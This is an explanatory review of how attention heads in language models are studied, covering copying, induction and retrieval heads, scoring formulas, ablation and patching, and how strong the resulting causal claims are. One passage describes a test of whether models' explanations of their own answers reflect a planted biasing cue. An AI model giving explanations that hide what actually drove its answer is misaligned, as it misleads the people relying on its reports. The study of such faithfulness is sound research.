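# Causal evidence about attention heads: what it establishes about copying, induction, retrieval and faithfulness to sources

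## What an attention head does, and three behaviours attributed to heads

An attention head is one of many small units inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It carries information from earlier positions in a text to the position where the model is working. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still study because of its size, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, have attributed three behaviours to particular heads: copying words, continuing a pattern that occurred earlier, and fetching a fact from a long document.

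The last of these matters in practice because people give language models contracts, papers and search results and want answers that come from them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, concluded that a model is faithful to its input document when its fetching heads are active and makes things up when they are not. How far experiments on heads can support such a conclusion depends on what a head computes and on what "copy" and "retrieve" mean.

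### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. A common word is usually one token, which includes the space before it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of " Ralph", which is a single token but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph, where no space precedes it. So the model may take two steps to produce a word that a reader would call copied, and the tokens in its answer may differ from those in the source.

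The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. Information that one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative.

Each layer has attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between positions, followed by an MLP layer, which transforms each position separately. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many researchers regard them as the main store of parametric knowledge, meaning information a model can output from its weights without being given it in the prompt.

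MLP layers process each position separately, so information from a document can reach the answer only through attention heads. The architecture therefore guarantees that some heads carry this information, and an experiment is informative only if it shows which heads do so, and how.

After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the stream at the final position with the unembedding vector of each token in the vocabulary. The result is that token's logit, its score as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to one. Only differences between logits affect these probabilities. If "Mary" has a logit 3.56 higher than "John", the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability. The model then picks or samples a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

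Because every component adds to the stream, the final logit is also a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it as one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original token vector. Researchers can therefore describe a single head's contribution to a single word. However, models normalise the stream before reading from it, so the size of each term depends somewhat on all the others. A head's output also feeds the layers above it, and those indirect effects are included in other components' terms.

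### One head, step by step

Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and a head working at the last token, "to". The head multiplies the stream at "to" by a weight matrix W_Q, which gives a query vector q. It multiplies the stream at every position j up to and including "to" by a second matrix, W_K, which gives a key vector k_j for each. The dot product of the query with a key measures how well the two match. The head divides these products by the square root of its own dimension d (often 64 or 128) and passes them through a softmax:

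a_j = softmax over j of (q · k_j / √d)

The numbers a_j, called the attention weights, are positive and sum to one, so more attention to "Mary" means less to the rest of the sentence.

A third matrix, W_V, turns the stream at each position into a value vector v_j, and a fourth, the output projection W_O, maps that vector back to the width of the residual stream. What the head writes on account of position j is

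o_j = a_j W_O v_j

and its whole output is the sum of these vectors over all positions. To see what this does for one candidate word y, take the dot product with that word's unembedding vector u_y, as Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, do:

contribution of position j to the logit of y = a_j × (u_y · W_O v_j)

The first factor comes from W_Q and W_K (the QK circuit) and determines where the head reads. The factor in brackets contains W_V and W_O (the OV circuit) and determines what the head writes after reading there. A position can have a large weight and a bracketed factor near zero, or the reverse.

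Elhage and colleagues saw effects of this separation in models they trained with a single layer of attention. Some heads raised the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Such a head must also raise the score of "bay" after "keep … in", because in a one-layer model what it writes depends on the word it reads, "keep", while the word it writes to affects only how strongly it attends.

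Most people who examine an attention head look at its QK half. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes that half as already legible, since anyone can plot an attention pattern. It describes the OV half as opaque, since a value vector is a dense list of numbers and there is no reason to expect them to correspond to anything a person could name.

The equations above give each head its own W_O, but software usually concatenates the heads' results and multiplies them by one large matrix. Although the two are algebraically equivalent, in the code each head has its own slice only before that multiplication. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing research code that zeroed a slice after the multiplication, which removed part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's.

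### Two heads with the same attention pattern

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two heads both put 0.6 of their attention on "Mary" and that nothing else they attend to affects the logit of "Mary". The bracketed factor is +5 for head A, so it adds 3 to that logit, and −5 for head B, so it subtracts 3. If the other logits don't change, head A multiplies the odds of "Mary" by about 20 and head B divides them by about 20, even though their attention plots would look the same.

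GPT-2 small contains something very close to this. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. They found three "name mover" heads, which attend strongly to the correct name (0.59 on average) and raise its logit. They also found two "negative name mover" heads, which attend to names in the same way but write in the opposite direction. To test what the heads write, they passed the vector of a name through each head's OV matrix and checked whether that name was among the five top-scoring tokens. For the name movers it was in more than 95% of cases, against less than 20% for an average head. For the negative heads they first flipped the sign of the matrix, and the figure was 98%, against 12% for an average head. It is unclear why a model would contain heads that lower the right answer's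 logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit the penalty in training for confident mistakes.

Attention weights can also misrank heads by importance. Gema and colleagues illustrate this with two heads that both attend to "Eiffel Tower" in a passage where the correct answer is "Yuki". One gives the phrase a weight of 0.30 and adds roughly nothing to the logit of "Yuki", while the other gives it 0.08 and adds 1.3. Elhage and colleagues also observed heads that attend to the first token of the text when nothing matches their query. The value vector there is small, so these heads output almost nothing.

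### Copying, induction and retrieval

A copying head raises the logit of the token it attends to. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a name mover attends to "Mary" and makes "Mary" more likely as the next word. This definition concerns only the OV circuit, not why the head attended to "Mary" rather than "John". In this case, other heads earlier in the model steer it away from the repeated name. Elhage and colleagues had trouble deciding what counts as copying. In somewhat larger models, they saw heads that carry over a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verbs. This is copying in a loose sense, but the strict definition excludes it because no token is copied.

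Induction adds a rule for choosing the position. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head attends to "sat" and raises its logit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two properties that it must show on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and it raises that token's logit. Random tokens suit this test because knowing which words usually follow others does not help predict them.

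The mechanism takes two heads in different layers:

1. At the first "sat", a head in an earlier layer attends one token back and writes into the stream, in effect, "the token before me was *cat*".
2. At the second "cat", the induction head forms a query that matches keys carrying that mark.
3. The best match is the position of the first "sat", so most of the attention goes there.
4. The OV circuit copies "sat" to the logits.

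The induction head could not locate the position to attend to without the earlier head, but a plot of the induction head's attention does not show the earlier head.

Retrieval is a task-level result in which a model is asked for something in a long context and gives an answer that contains it. The standard test is the needle test, which hides one relevant sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text. Wu and colleagues hid a sentence whose advice for a sunny day in San Francisco was to "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park", and then asked the model about it. They called heads "retrieval heads" if, while the model is repeating the needle in its answer, they often attend most strongly to the needle token that the model is producing.

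This criterion counts only literal copying as retrieval, although the word "retrieval" doesn't imply copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues that it can miss heads that help a model paraphrase or reason over a passage. The "Yuki" example is similar, since no head attends to the answer word. Which heads count as retrieval heads therefore depends on the score used to find them.

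The terms copying, induction and retrieval overlap because they describe different things. Every induction head copies, by definition, but a name mover copies without following the induction rule. Retrieval may use either or neither. For example, once the model has written "eat a", an induction head could supply "sandwich" because "eat a sandwich" occurred earlier. It would then score well as a retrieval head even though nothing it did depended on the question.

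### Scans, interventions and three questions

A scan scores every head on its recorded activity or its weights, for instance by how often its strongest attention falls on the token the model is about to write. The scan doesn't change the model, so it only produces a list of candidate heads whose activity correlates with the behaviour.

In an intervention, researchers change the model's internal activity while it runs, for instance by replacing one head's output with zeros, and compare the model's output with that of an unmodified run. If the two differ, the altered signal had an effect in those runs.

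*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the field's shift from plotting attention to intervening on heads as a move from correlation to causal evidence. A dispute over attention weights prompted much of this shift. Jain and Wallace found that changing the attention weights of text classifiers often had little effect on their predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this did not fully rule out an explanatory role for the weights, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026). Interventions are the better evidence, but a successful one mainly answers one of at least three questions people ask about a head.

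Removing a head tests whether it takes part in a behaviour. Huang gave GPT-2 lists of four unrelated words, each repeated with the last word missing, and removed heads one at a time. The model's confidence in the missing word fell much further without five of the heads than without heads picked at random.

*What does the head compute?* Huang does not claim that the five heads perform induction, although the task looks like a pure case of it. Three of them are in the first layer, so they cannot perform induction by the mechanism above, which needs information from an earlier head. These three may prepare something that later heads use, or removing them may simply disturb the model. Knowing a head's attention rule is also not enough to determine its function. In the Mary and John sentences, Wang and colleagues found induction heads whose output signalled to later heads that "John" had occurred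 twice, which has little to do with predicting the next word.

Later sections use "source faithfulness" to mean that an answer depends causally on the document. The behaviour of attention heads only partly explains whether an answer has this property. Wu and colleagues saw models answer from an irrelevant part of the text while their retrieval heads were active and pointed at the wrong section. They also chose needles that the model could not have learned beforehand, which is good design, but real documents contain many facts that a model has already learned. Suppose a report mentions that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the model, asked where the tower stands, answers "Paris". A copying head may well have read the word in the report and raised its logit, but the model might have given the same answer without the report. In that case, the answer would not be source-faithful.

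## Stating a claim that an experiment can test

"This head does retrieval" is too loose for an experiment to refute. If removing the head changes nothing, someone can reply that it does another kind of retrieval. If removing it ruins the answers, it may simply be a head that every task needs. A researcher can fix this by specifying five things. For an invented head H in a model that answers questions about long texts, they might be:

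- the behaviour: asked where the baker Ilse Varga moved, the model names the city given in one sentence of the text;
- the prompts: 200 long texts with invented facts of this kind, which the model cannot know from training, half for choosing H and half for testing it;
- the intervention: replacing H's output with its average output on unrelated texts;
- the outcome measure: how far the log-probability of the right city falls;
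- the refuting result: a fall no larger than the one from doing the same to other heads in H's layer.

This claim is much narrower than the original sentence. It covers one model and one kind of question, and it leaves open how H contributes.

### A ladder of claims

Huang orders claims about heads by strength: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. The claim about head H is worded differently at each level.

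| Rung | Claim about H | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | When the model names the right city, H usually attends to that city in the text. | Recorded attention, for right and wrong answers |
| Decodability | H's output contains enough information to tell which city the text names. | A simple classifier that predicts the city from H's output on new prompts |
| Intervention effect | Replacing H's output makes the right city less likely, and does so more than for comparable heads. | The intervention above, on prompts that played no part in choosing H, with matched controls |
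| Specific causal contribution | The loss is larger for questions about the text than for tasks that need no lookup. | The same intervention on a second task, and the same contrast for random heads |
| Mechanistic role | H matches the question to a sentence in the text and copies the city from it. | Interventions on H's inputs and outputs that change where it reads and what it writes, as the claim predicts |

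Huang names the two lowest rungs without defining them, but both terms have standard meanings. A probe is a classifier that reads information out of a model's internal vectors, and information is decodable if a probe can extract it.

A head can fail the test for a lower rung and still meet the test for a higher one. For example, removing a first-layer head that later heads depend on may greatly harm the model's performance, even though the head never attends to the answer and a probe can't detect the answer in its output. Huang places the five heads from the word-list experiment on the third rung, and would want further evidence to place them on the fifth rung, such as activation patching or a study of how the heads' behaviour varies with the input.

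### Pearl's three levels and the estimand

The two lowest rungs need only recordings of the model, while the others need interventions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw this line with three levels of causal question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished:

1. Association: do A and B occur together?
2. Intervention: does changing A change B?
3. Counterfactual: in this particular case, would B have been different if A had been?

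Evidence for a claim at one level does not establish a claim at the next. Probes could read the part of speech of each word from BERT, an older language model, with over 97% accuracy, but this does not by itself show that BERT represents parts of speech, as people often assumed. Hewitt and Liang, as Joshi and colleagues recount, found that similar probes could also learn randomly assigned labels, and Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe extracts a property is not correlated with how much the model's task depends on it.

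Their example for the second level is head 9.6 of GPT-2 small (head 6 in layer 9), in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Suppose a researcher replaces the head's output with the output it produces when the names are swapped, and the model shifts towards the other name. Then intervening on this head changes the answer on these prompts. It doesn't follow that the result holds for all such sentences, or that head 9.6 is *the* mechanism, since other heads may be able to do the same.

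Third-level questions concern a single run. In Pearl's scheme, answering one takes three steps: infer the hidden factors that shaped the observed run, change A, and work out the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching performs only the second step, so most counterfactual claims about language models are really second-level claims. They put "this head is necessary" on the third level for the same reason.

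This seems too strict. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without H, whereas a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. If the software is deterministic, no hidden factor differs between the runs. Deciding what to hold fixed is harder, because changing H's output also changes what later layers compute. Joshi and colleagues themselves say that when patching amounts to a counterfactual is an open question.

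The distinction matters to anyone checking an answer against its source. Measuring whether removing H lowers a model's average score on needle tests answers a second-level question. That average may not show whether the model would have given a particular answer about a contract without the clause it cites, which is a third-level question.

A question at the right level still needs a precise target. Statisticians call this the estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. For H it could be

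τ = average over prompts x of [ log p(y | x) − log p(y | x, do(h = h̄)) ]

where y is the right city, h is H's output, h̄ is its average output on unrelated texts, and do(…) is Pearl's notation for setting a variable by hand. The average runs over all prompts of the kind described, and the researcher estimates it from the 100 in the test half.

Changing any part of this changes the estimand. If the intervention cuts the probability of the right city from 0.6 to 0.3, that prompt adds a loss of 0.69 in natural log probability to the average. A researcher who measures accuracy instead records no loss if the city is still the model's first choice. Either result could be reported as H's importance for retrieval.

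Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often papers claim more than their methods can show. For 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers, they compared the level of the method with the level suggested by the wording. The wording went further than the method in 53.5% of cases, typically by calling a patching result "the circuit" or using "encodes" to describe a probe result.

This figure is uncertain. A language model made the first annotations under human oversight, and when seven models repeated the annotation, their agreement about the wording fell below a preset threshold. If stock phrases such as "the circuit" don't count against a paper, the rate drops to 47%. The scale is also inconsistent. The annotation guide puts "encodes" on the third level, but a checklist in the same paper treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. Joshi and colleagues present the result as a finding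 about vocabulary, not about whether the experiments are sound.

### The assumptions behind a causal claim

Inferring a mechanism from the result of an intervention requires further assumptions. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), which calls on the field to disclose these "identification assumptions", lists three for activation patching: the components under study include every causal path to the behaviour, the patch doesn't activate a path that is normally dormant, and the outcome measure captures what matters about the behaviour. A large patching effect is not evidence for the second assumption, because a dormant path could have produced the effect.

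Lin and Liu audited ten papers, which they chose to cover four kinds of method, and coded each on four questions.

| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and name a basis for it? | 0 explicit with a basis, 2 explicit without one, 8 implicit |
| Does the main text state its identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 in part, 4 not at all |
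| Does the paper include a test that could refute the claim? | 0 yes, 3 a sensitivity analysis only, 7 no |
| Does a score, such as an ablation effect, stand in for the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

The two papers that kept scores and assumptions apart were both critiques of existing methods.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that ten hand-picked papers cannot show how common the pattern is. A single person coded those papers. They extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders, who again found no dedicated section on assumptions. This adds very little evidence, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether the paper contains such a section. The coders also disagreed often. Depending on how their disagreements are resolved, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of the assumptions.

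The audit is best read as ten documented examples. These are enough to support the main argument that readers cannot judge a causal claim without knowing its assumptions. Lin and Liu want authors to number their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed.

### Several circuits can fit the same behaviour

More than one explanation can fit a network's behaviour, although researchers easily assume, without saying so, that only one is correct. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on very small networks. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible sub-network on its own, with the rest deleted, and 85 of them reproduced the behaviour perfectly. For each of these circuits, they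 looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates and found about 536 on average. That makes some 45,500 explanations of one tiny network, most of them incompatible with one another, and preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow them to one.

Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot distinguish. Those experiments can identify only what all the hypotheses in the class have in common. For example, replacing H's output lowers the log-probability of the right city by the measured amount whichever circuit one prefers, but whether H belongs to the retrieval circuit may depend on that choice.

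It is unclear how far this applies to language models, because Méloux and colleagues used toy networks without attention heads. The median number of explanations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, which suggests that large models would have even more. But the number fell as a network learned more tasks at once, up to four, and language models learn many more. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

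Méloux and colleagues also discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the model does and lets people control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but give identical predictions. This position is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which route through the model produced an answer.

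### Choosing a result that would refute the claim

A control can rule out a rival explanation only if it is designed to test that explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposed a standard for such controls while studying whether a model explaining its own answer uses what caused that answer. The cause was a planted sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, which made three models pick that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often.

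The standard pairs each favourable result with a control that goes through the same procedure but lacks the identity of the variable under test. Only the excess counts as evidence:

specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

In one test, Eftekharizadeh copied internal activity from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This moved the output measure by 0.194. Activity from a run in which the expert had named a different option moved it by 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from inserting activity from another run, whatever it contained, rather than from transferring information about the expert's choice. The equivalent test for H would insert H's output from a text that names another city. If H carries the city, the model should shift towards that other city, not just become less sure of the first.

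The choice of control can determine whether an experiment supports a claim. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the internal activity that predicted which option the expert had named. Edits along it had a clearly larger effect than edits along a random direction of similar geometry, but a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. This second control may be too strict. It used the same recorded differences between options, so the scrambled direction may have kept some information about the expert's choice, and a real effect could then fail the test.

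That possibility is another reason to interpret failure cautiously, as the standard does. A claim that fails its control is called "not established" rather than false, because the information may travel by a path that the experiment did not alter. Passing does not prove a claim either. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real edits and the control edits differed in size, which may explain the result. Eftekharizadeh also fixed the procedure and thresholds before looking at the test data, because anyone who keeps trying methods will eventually find one that passes.

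### Reporting suggestive evidence

These requirements would be a heavy burden on someone taking a first look at a model, and their proponents allow for exploratory work. Joshi and colleagues write that their checklist is not meant to discourage exploration, and Lin and Liu exempt papers that describe their findings without causal language. Exploratory papers may report weak evidence if they label it as weak, as Olsson and colleagues did when they graded their evidence on induction heads by strength.

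One of Huang's results shows why the label is useful. The five heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic, which would put them on the fourth rung, but about 8% of random sets of five heads showed a contrast at least as large. Huang called this "suggestive rather than conclusive". In a larger rerun, planned in advance, the figure was 27%, which weakened the evidence for specificity but did not require Huang to correct the cautious wording.

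Authors seldom add such a label. The survey by Joshi and colleagues found 99 claims whose wording went further than the method supported, and the annotators noted an explicit hedge in three of them.

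## Scanning a model for candidate heads

The previous section tested head H, which someone had already picked. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads and more than half a million pairs of heads, so most researchers lack the compute to intervene on all of them with long prompts. They usually scan the model first and then intervene on the heads that score highest.

Some scores use only a head's attention weights, which come from the QK circuit, some use only its OV circuit, and some use both. A head can therefore rank near the top on one score and near the bottom on another.

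### The induction score

An induction head attends from the current token to the token that followed its previous occurrence. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, give an explicit formula for how strongly a head does this. They take N tokens, write them out twice, and average the head's attention from the second copy to the positions that the induction rule picks:

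I = 1/(N − 1) × sum of a(i, i − N + 1), for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

Here a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. In the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, N is 5 and the second A is at position 6, so the formula uses the attention weight from position 6 to position 2, where the first B is. If the head gives the right positions weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, it scores 0.8. Bajaj and colleagues used 1,000 tokens, and at that length a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.0007.

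Small details of the prompt can affect a head's score. In one test on random tokens, Olsson and colleagues forgot the special token that normally opens a text, and some heads that matched prefixes on real text scored anomalously low.

The size of the score is hard to interpret. Olsson and colleagues found a continuum of scores, with a clear subset of heads far above chance. Bajaj and colleagues report average scores of 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.54 for the base version of Mistral-7B, and say that most heads in a model score about the same. If the Qwen figure is taken literally, the average head spends about a quarter of its attention on one position out of more than a thousand. That doesn't fit well with the idea of a few specialised heads, and may result from how the score was calculated. It is safer to use the score to rank heads within one model than to read a value such as 0.5 as proof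 that a head performs induction.

The formula also contains no value vector, so it covers only half of the definition of an induction head. The head must also raise the logit of the token it attends to. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues saw a few heads that match prefixes well but score negatively on copying.

### Copying scores and the eigenvalue test

A researcher can score copying from a model's activity or from its weights. The activity-based score is position j's contribution to the logit of x, a_j × (u_x · W_O v_j), where x is the token at position j. Olsson and colleagues first subtract the average contribution over all tokens in the vocabulary, since adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change any probability. A positive result means that the head made x more likely by attending to it, at least in that prompt.

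The weight-based version needs no prompts. Elhage and colleagues proposed it for the small models described earlier. Let W_E be the matrix that turns tokens into their starting vectors and W_U the matrix whose rows are the unembedding vectors. Multiplying these by the head's own matrices gives

M = W_U W_O W_V W_E

The entry in row y and column x is how much the head adds to the logit of y when it attends only to x. Copying corresponds to large positive numbers on the diagonal, where x and y are the same token. The matrix is about 50,000 by 50,000, but its rank is only the head's dimension, 64 or 128 (*[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

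An eigenvector of M is a weighted mix of tokens that M only rescales, and the eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. If λ is positive, attending to the mix raises the logits of the same mix. If λ is negative, it lowers them. Because of the low rank, at most 64 or 128 eigenvalues differ from zero, and one can calculate them from the much smaller matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O. A convenient summary is

sum of λ / sum of |λ|

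which equals 1 when all the non-zero eigenvalues are positive and −1 when all are negative.

The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, so a high value means that the head copies on average, though it may do the opposite for particular tokens. Suppose a language has only two words. Attending to the first lowers its own logit by 1 and raises the second's by 2. Attending to the second raises its own logit by 5 and lowers the first's by 4. The eigenvalues are 1 and 3, so the summary equals 1, the maximum, even though the head makes the first word less likely whenever it attends to that word.

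The test also doesn't measure attention, so a head may pass it but rarely attend to a word worth copying. M describes a head that reads the token's starting vector, but in deeper models a head in a late layer reads a residual stream that many heads and MLP layers have already added to. Olsson and colleagues gave this sort of difficulty as their reason for defining induction heads by behaviour instead of by weights.

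### The retrieval score

Wu and colleagues score heads while a model answers a needle test. When the model writes a token w, a head gets credit for copying it if w occurs in the needle and the position with the head's largest attention weight lies in the needle and holds w. The score is

retrieval score = needle tokens that the head copied / all needle tokens

A head that meets the condition for 9 of a needle's 10 tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues tested each model about 600 times, hiding each of three needles at ten depths in texts of 20 lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens. They averaged each head's scores and called it a retrieval head if the average exceeded 0.1.

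About 3 to 6% of heads in the tested models passed this threshold, and 45 to 73% scored exactly zero. The rest, between a quarter and a half of all heads, scored between 0 and 0.1. The number of retrieval heads in a model therefore depends heavily on the threshold.

An average of 0.1 can also come from a head that copies one token of a ten-token needle in every test, or from one that copies the whole needle in a tenth of the tests. Wu and colleagues separate such cases with a second measure, activation frequency, the share of tests in which a head copies at least one token. In a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, 12 heads had an activation frequency of 1, as did 36 heads in Yi-6B.

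The score counts only the largest attention weight. A head gets full credit for giving the right token 0.05 if every other token gets less, but no credit for giving it 0.45 if the first token of the text gets 0.46. The score also doesn't depend on the OV circuit, so a head could get full credit while writing nothing that affects the answer.

The score counts only literal copying, so it is close to zero on other kinds of retrieval. Gema and colleagues calculated it on NoLiMa, a set of needle tests whose questions require the model to understand the needle instead of matching words. The top head's average score fell from 0.97 on ordinary needle tests to 0.03 on NoLiMa. Gema and colleagues attribute this drop to the scoring criterion, not to a difference in how the model retrieves.

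### Logit-Contribution Scoring

Gema and colleagues designed Logit-Contribution Scoring to cover both halves of a head. It starts from the contribution a_j × (u_y · W_O v_j) of position j to the logit of the correct answer token y, which they write as φ_j. They add up these contributions over the n positions of the needle and compare the total with what a stretch of the same length contributes elsewhere. If the model can attend to N positions in all,

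Φ⁺ = sum of φ_j over the needle

Φ⁻ = n/(N − n) × sum of φ_j over all other positions

and the head's score is the average of Φ⁺ − Φ⁻ over every step at which the model writes a correct answer token. The subtraction cancels the contribution of heads that push towards the answer token wherever they read, for example because the token is common.

In the "Eiffel Tower" example, ranking by attention would put the head with a weight of 0.30 first. Logit-Contribution Scoring puts the head with a weight of 0.08 first, because it contributes 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki" and the other head contributes about 0. The two heads would both have a retrieval score of zero, because "Eiffel Tower" is not "Yuki".

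Gema and colleagues also give an example for a whole needle, using illustrative numbers. The needle takes up 12 tokens of a 3,000-token text and contributes 4.7 to the logit. The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, or 0.23 when scaled to the needle's length, so the difference is about 4.5. The rest of the text contributes 12 times as much as the needle but is 249 times as long. A high score therefore means that the needle contributes a lot for its length, though most of the head's contribution can still come from the rest of the text.

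The new score and the retrieval score should agree when retrieval is literal copying. Gema and colleagues show that the two scores identify the same heads at a given step if three conditions hold: the head writes roughly the unembedding vector of the token it attends to, the unembedding vectors of different tokens are nearly at right angles, and the head's attention falls almost entirely on one position. The first condition fails when a head writes something other than the token it attends to.

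The score's main weakness is that it measures only the direct path from the head to the logits. It leaves out the rescaling of the stream before the last step, later heads that amplify or cancel what the head wrote, and MLP layers that transform it. A head whose output points towards the answer only after an MLP layer has processed it will score low, however much the answer depends on it. A tuned lens, a learned linear correction for each layer, can in principle account for the rescaling and the later heads, but not for the MLP layers. Gema and colleagues tried one on Gemma-3-27B and found two heads in layer 11 that the direct score had missed.

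Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) acknowledge the same weakness in a related score for a classifier that detects malicious prompts. They multiply a head's direct effect on the classifier's output by two estimates of how much the head and its layer add to the residual stream. However, they still calculate the direct effect by projecting both early and late layers onto the final logits.

Logit-Contribution Scoring also uses only trials that the model answered correctly, so it shows which heads push towards the right answer in those trials, but not what the heads did in trials the model failed.

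### How far detectors agree

Scores that measure the same property should select much the same heads. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) compares two attention-based detectors while studying RoPE, the method most open models use to encode word order. The simpler detector records how often, at the position where the answer is due, a head's largest attention weight falls anywhere in the needle. The stricter one measures attention from the answer's tokens back to the needle. Gema and colleagues compared their score with activation patching. They removed or scrambled the needle, restored one head's activity from a normal run, and measured how far the right answer's logit recovered relative to that of its strongest competitor.

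| Detectors compared | Model | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Simple and strict attention scores (Bayram) | OLMo-2-7B | Rank correlation 0.54; 47% overlap of selected heads |
| Simple and strict attention scores (Bayram) | Qwen2.5-7B | 22% overlap of selected heads |
| Logit-Contribution Scoring and activation patching (Gema and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 2 of the top 10 heads in common |
| Logit-Contribution Scoring and activation patching (Gema and colleagues) | Gemma-3-12B | 3 of the top 10 heads in common |

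Bayram measures overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one, which somewhat understates how much the lists agree. With lists of equal length, an overlap of 22% means that the detectors share about 36% of each list, and 47% means about 64%. Random lists of the size Bayram reports would share about 8%. The detectors therefore agree more than chance would predict, but in Qwen most of the heads on one list are missing from the other. Bayram gives no rank correlation for Qwen because 86% of its heads score exactly zero.

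The simple detector found between 81 and 95 retrieval heads in OLMo, depending on the text lengths and threshold, so even a single detector's list varies with its settings.

Conclusions about the heads as a group depended less on the choice of detector. Bayram found that retrieval heads have larger query weights than other heads in OLMo and smaller ones in Qwen, and both detectors gave this result despite the small overlap between the heads they identified. A claim about what retrieval heads tend to have in common may therefore hold under a different detector even when a claim about one particular head does not, but this evidence covers only one property and two models.

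Claims about where in a model retrieval takes place also depend on the choice of scoring method. In the three Qwen3 models that Gema and colleagues scanned, the top groups of heads by Logit-Contribution Scoring all lie in the last quarter of the layers, while the retrieval score also selects much earlier heads. A direct-path score such as Logit-Contribution Scoring favors late heads because fewer layers can alter what they write. Most of the top heads found by activation patching were also in late layers, so the formula probably does not fully explain the pattern. Gema and colleagues still warn against treating their map as showing where retrieval takes place.

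On Gemma-3-12B, their score also selected several heads in the first layer that patching did not. They could not tell whether the score counted an effect that later layers cancel, or whether these heads do matter but other heads compensate when patching tests them one at a time.

### Changing the document and scoring the attention

*MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) presents a method for finding the passages and pictures in a long document that support a given answer. To choose its heads, it runs the model twice on each labelled example, once normally and once with the evidence replaced by text of the same length, or a picture of the same size, from another document. For each head it then calculates

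effect = attention to the evidence in the normal run − attention to the same positions in the altered run

averaged over the words of the question and the answer. It multiplies this by a weight that approaches zero for heads that spread their attention evenly. If a head gives the evidence 0.40 normally and 0.05 after the swap, its effect is 0.35 before weighting.

This improves on plain attention because a head that always attends to the same part of the page, whatever it contains, scores about zero. Because the experimenter deliberately changed the evidence, the result also supports the causal claim that the head's attention depends on what the evidence contains.

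The paper calls this quantity an indirect effect and the method causal mediation analysis, which suggests more. In mediation analysis the claim concerns a chain, here from the evidence through the head to the answer. The indirect effect is the change in the answer when the head behaves as it would with the altered evidence and everything else stays as it was:

indirect effect = answer score (normal document, head as in the altered run) − answer score (normal document, head as in the normal run)

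The method measures only the link from the evidence to the head. It doesn't change the head's activity or measure the answer. The answer is part of the prompt in both runs, so the model can't give a different one. A head that attends to the evidence but writes nothing useful, like the one with a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower", could get a top score. The method is still a scan by the definitions used here, although it covers two runs instead of one.

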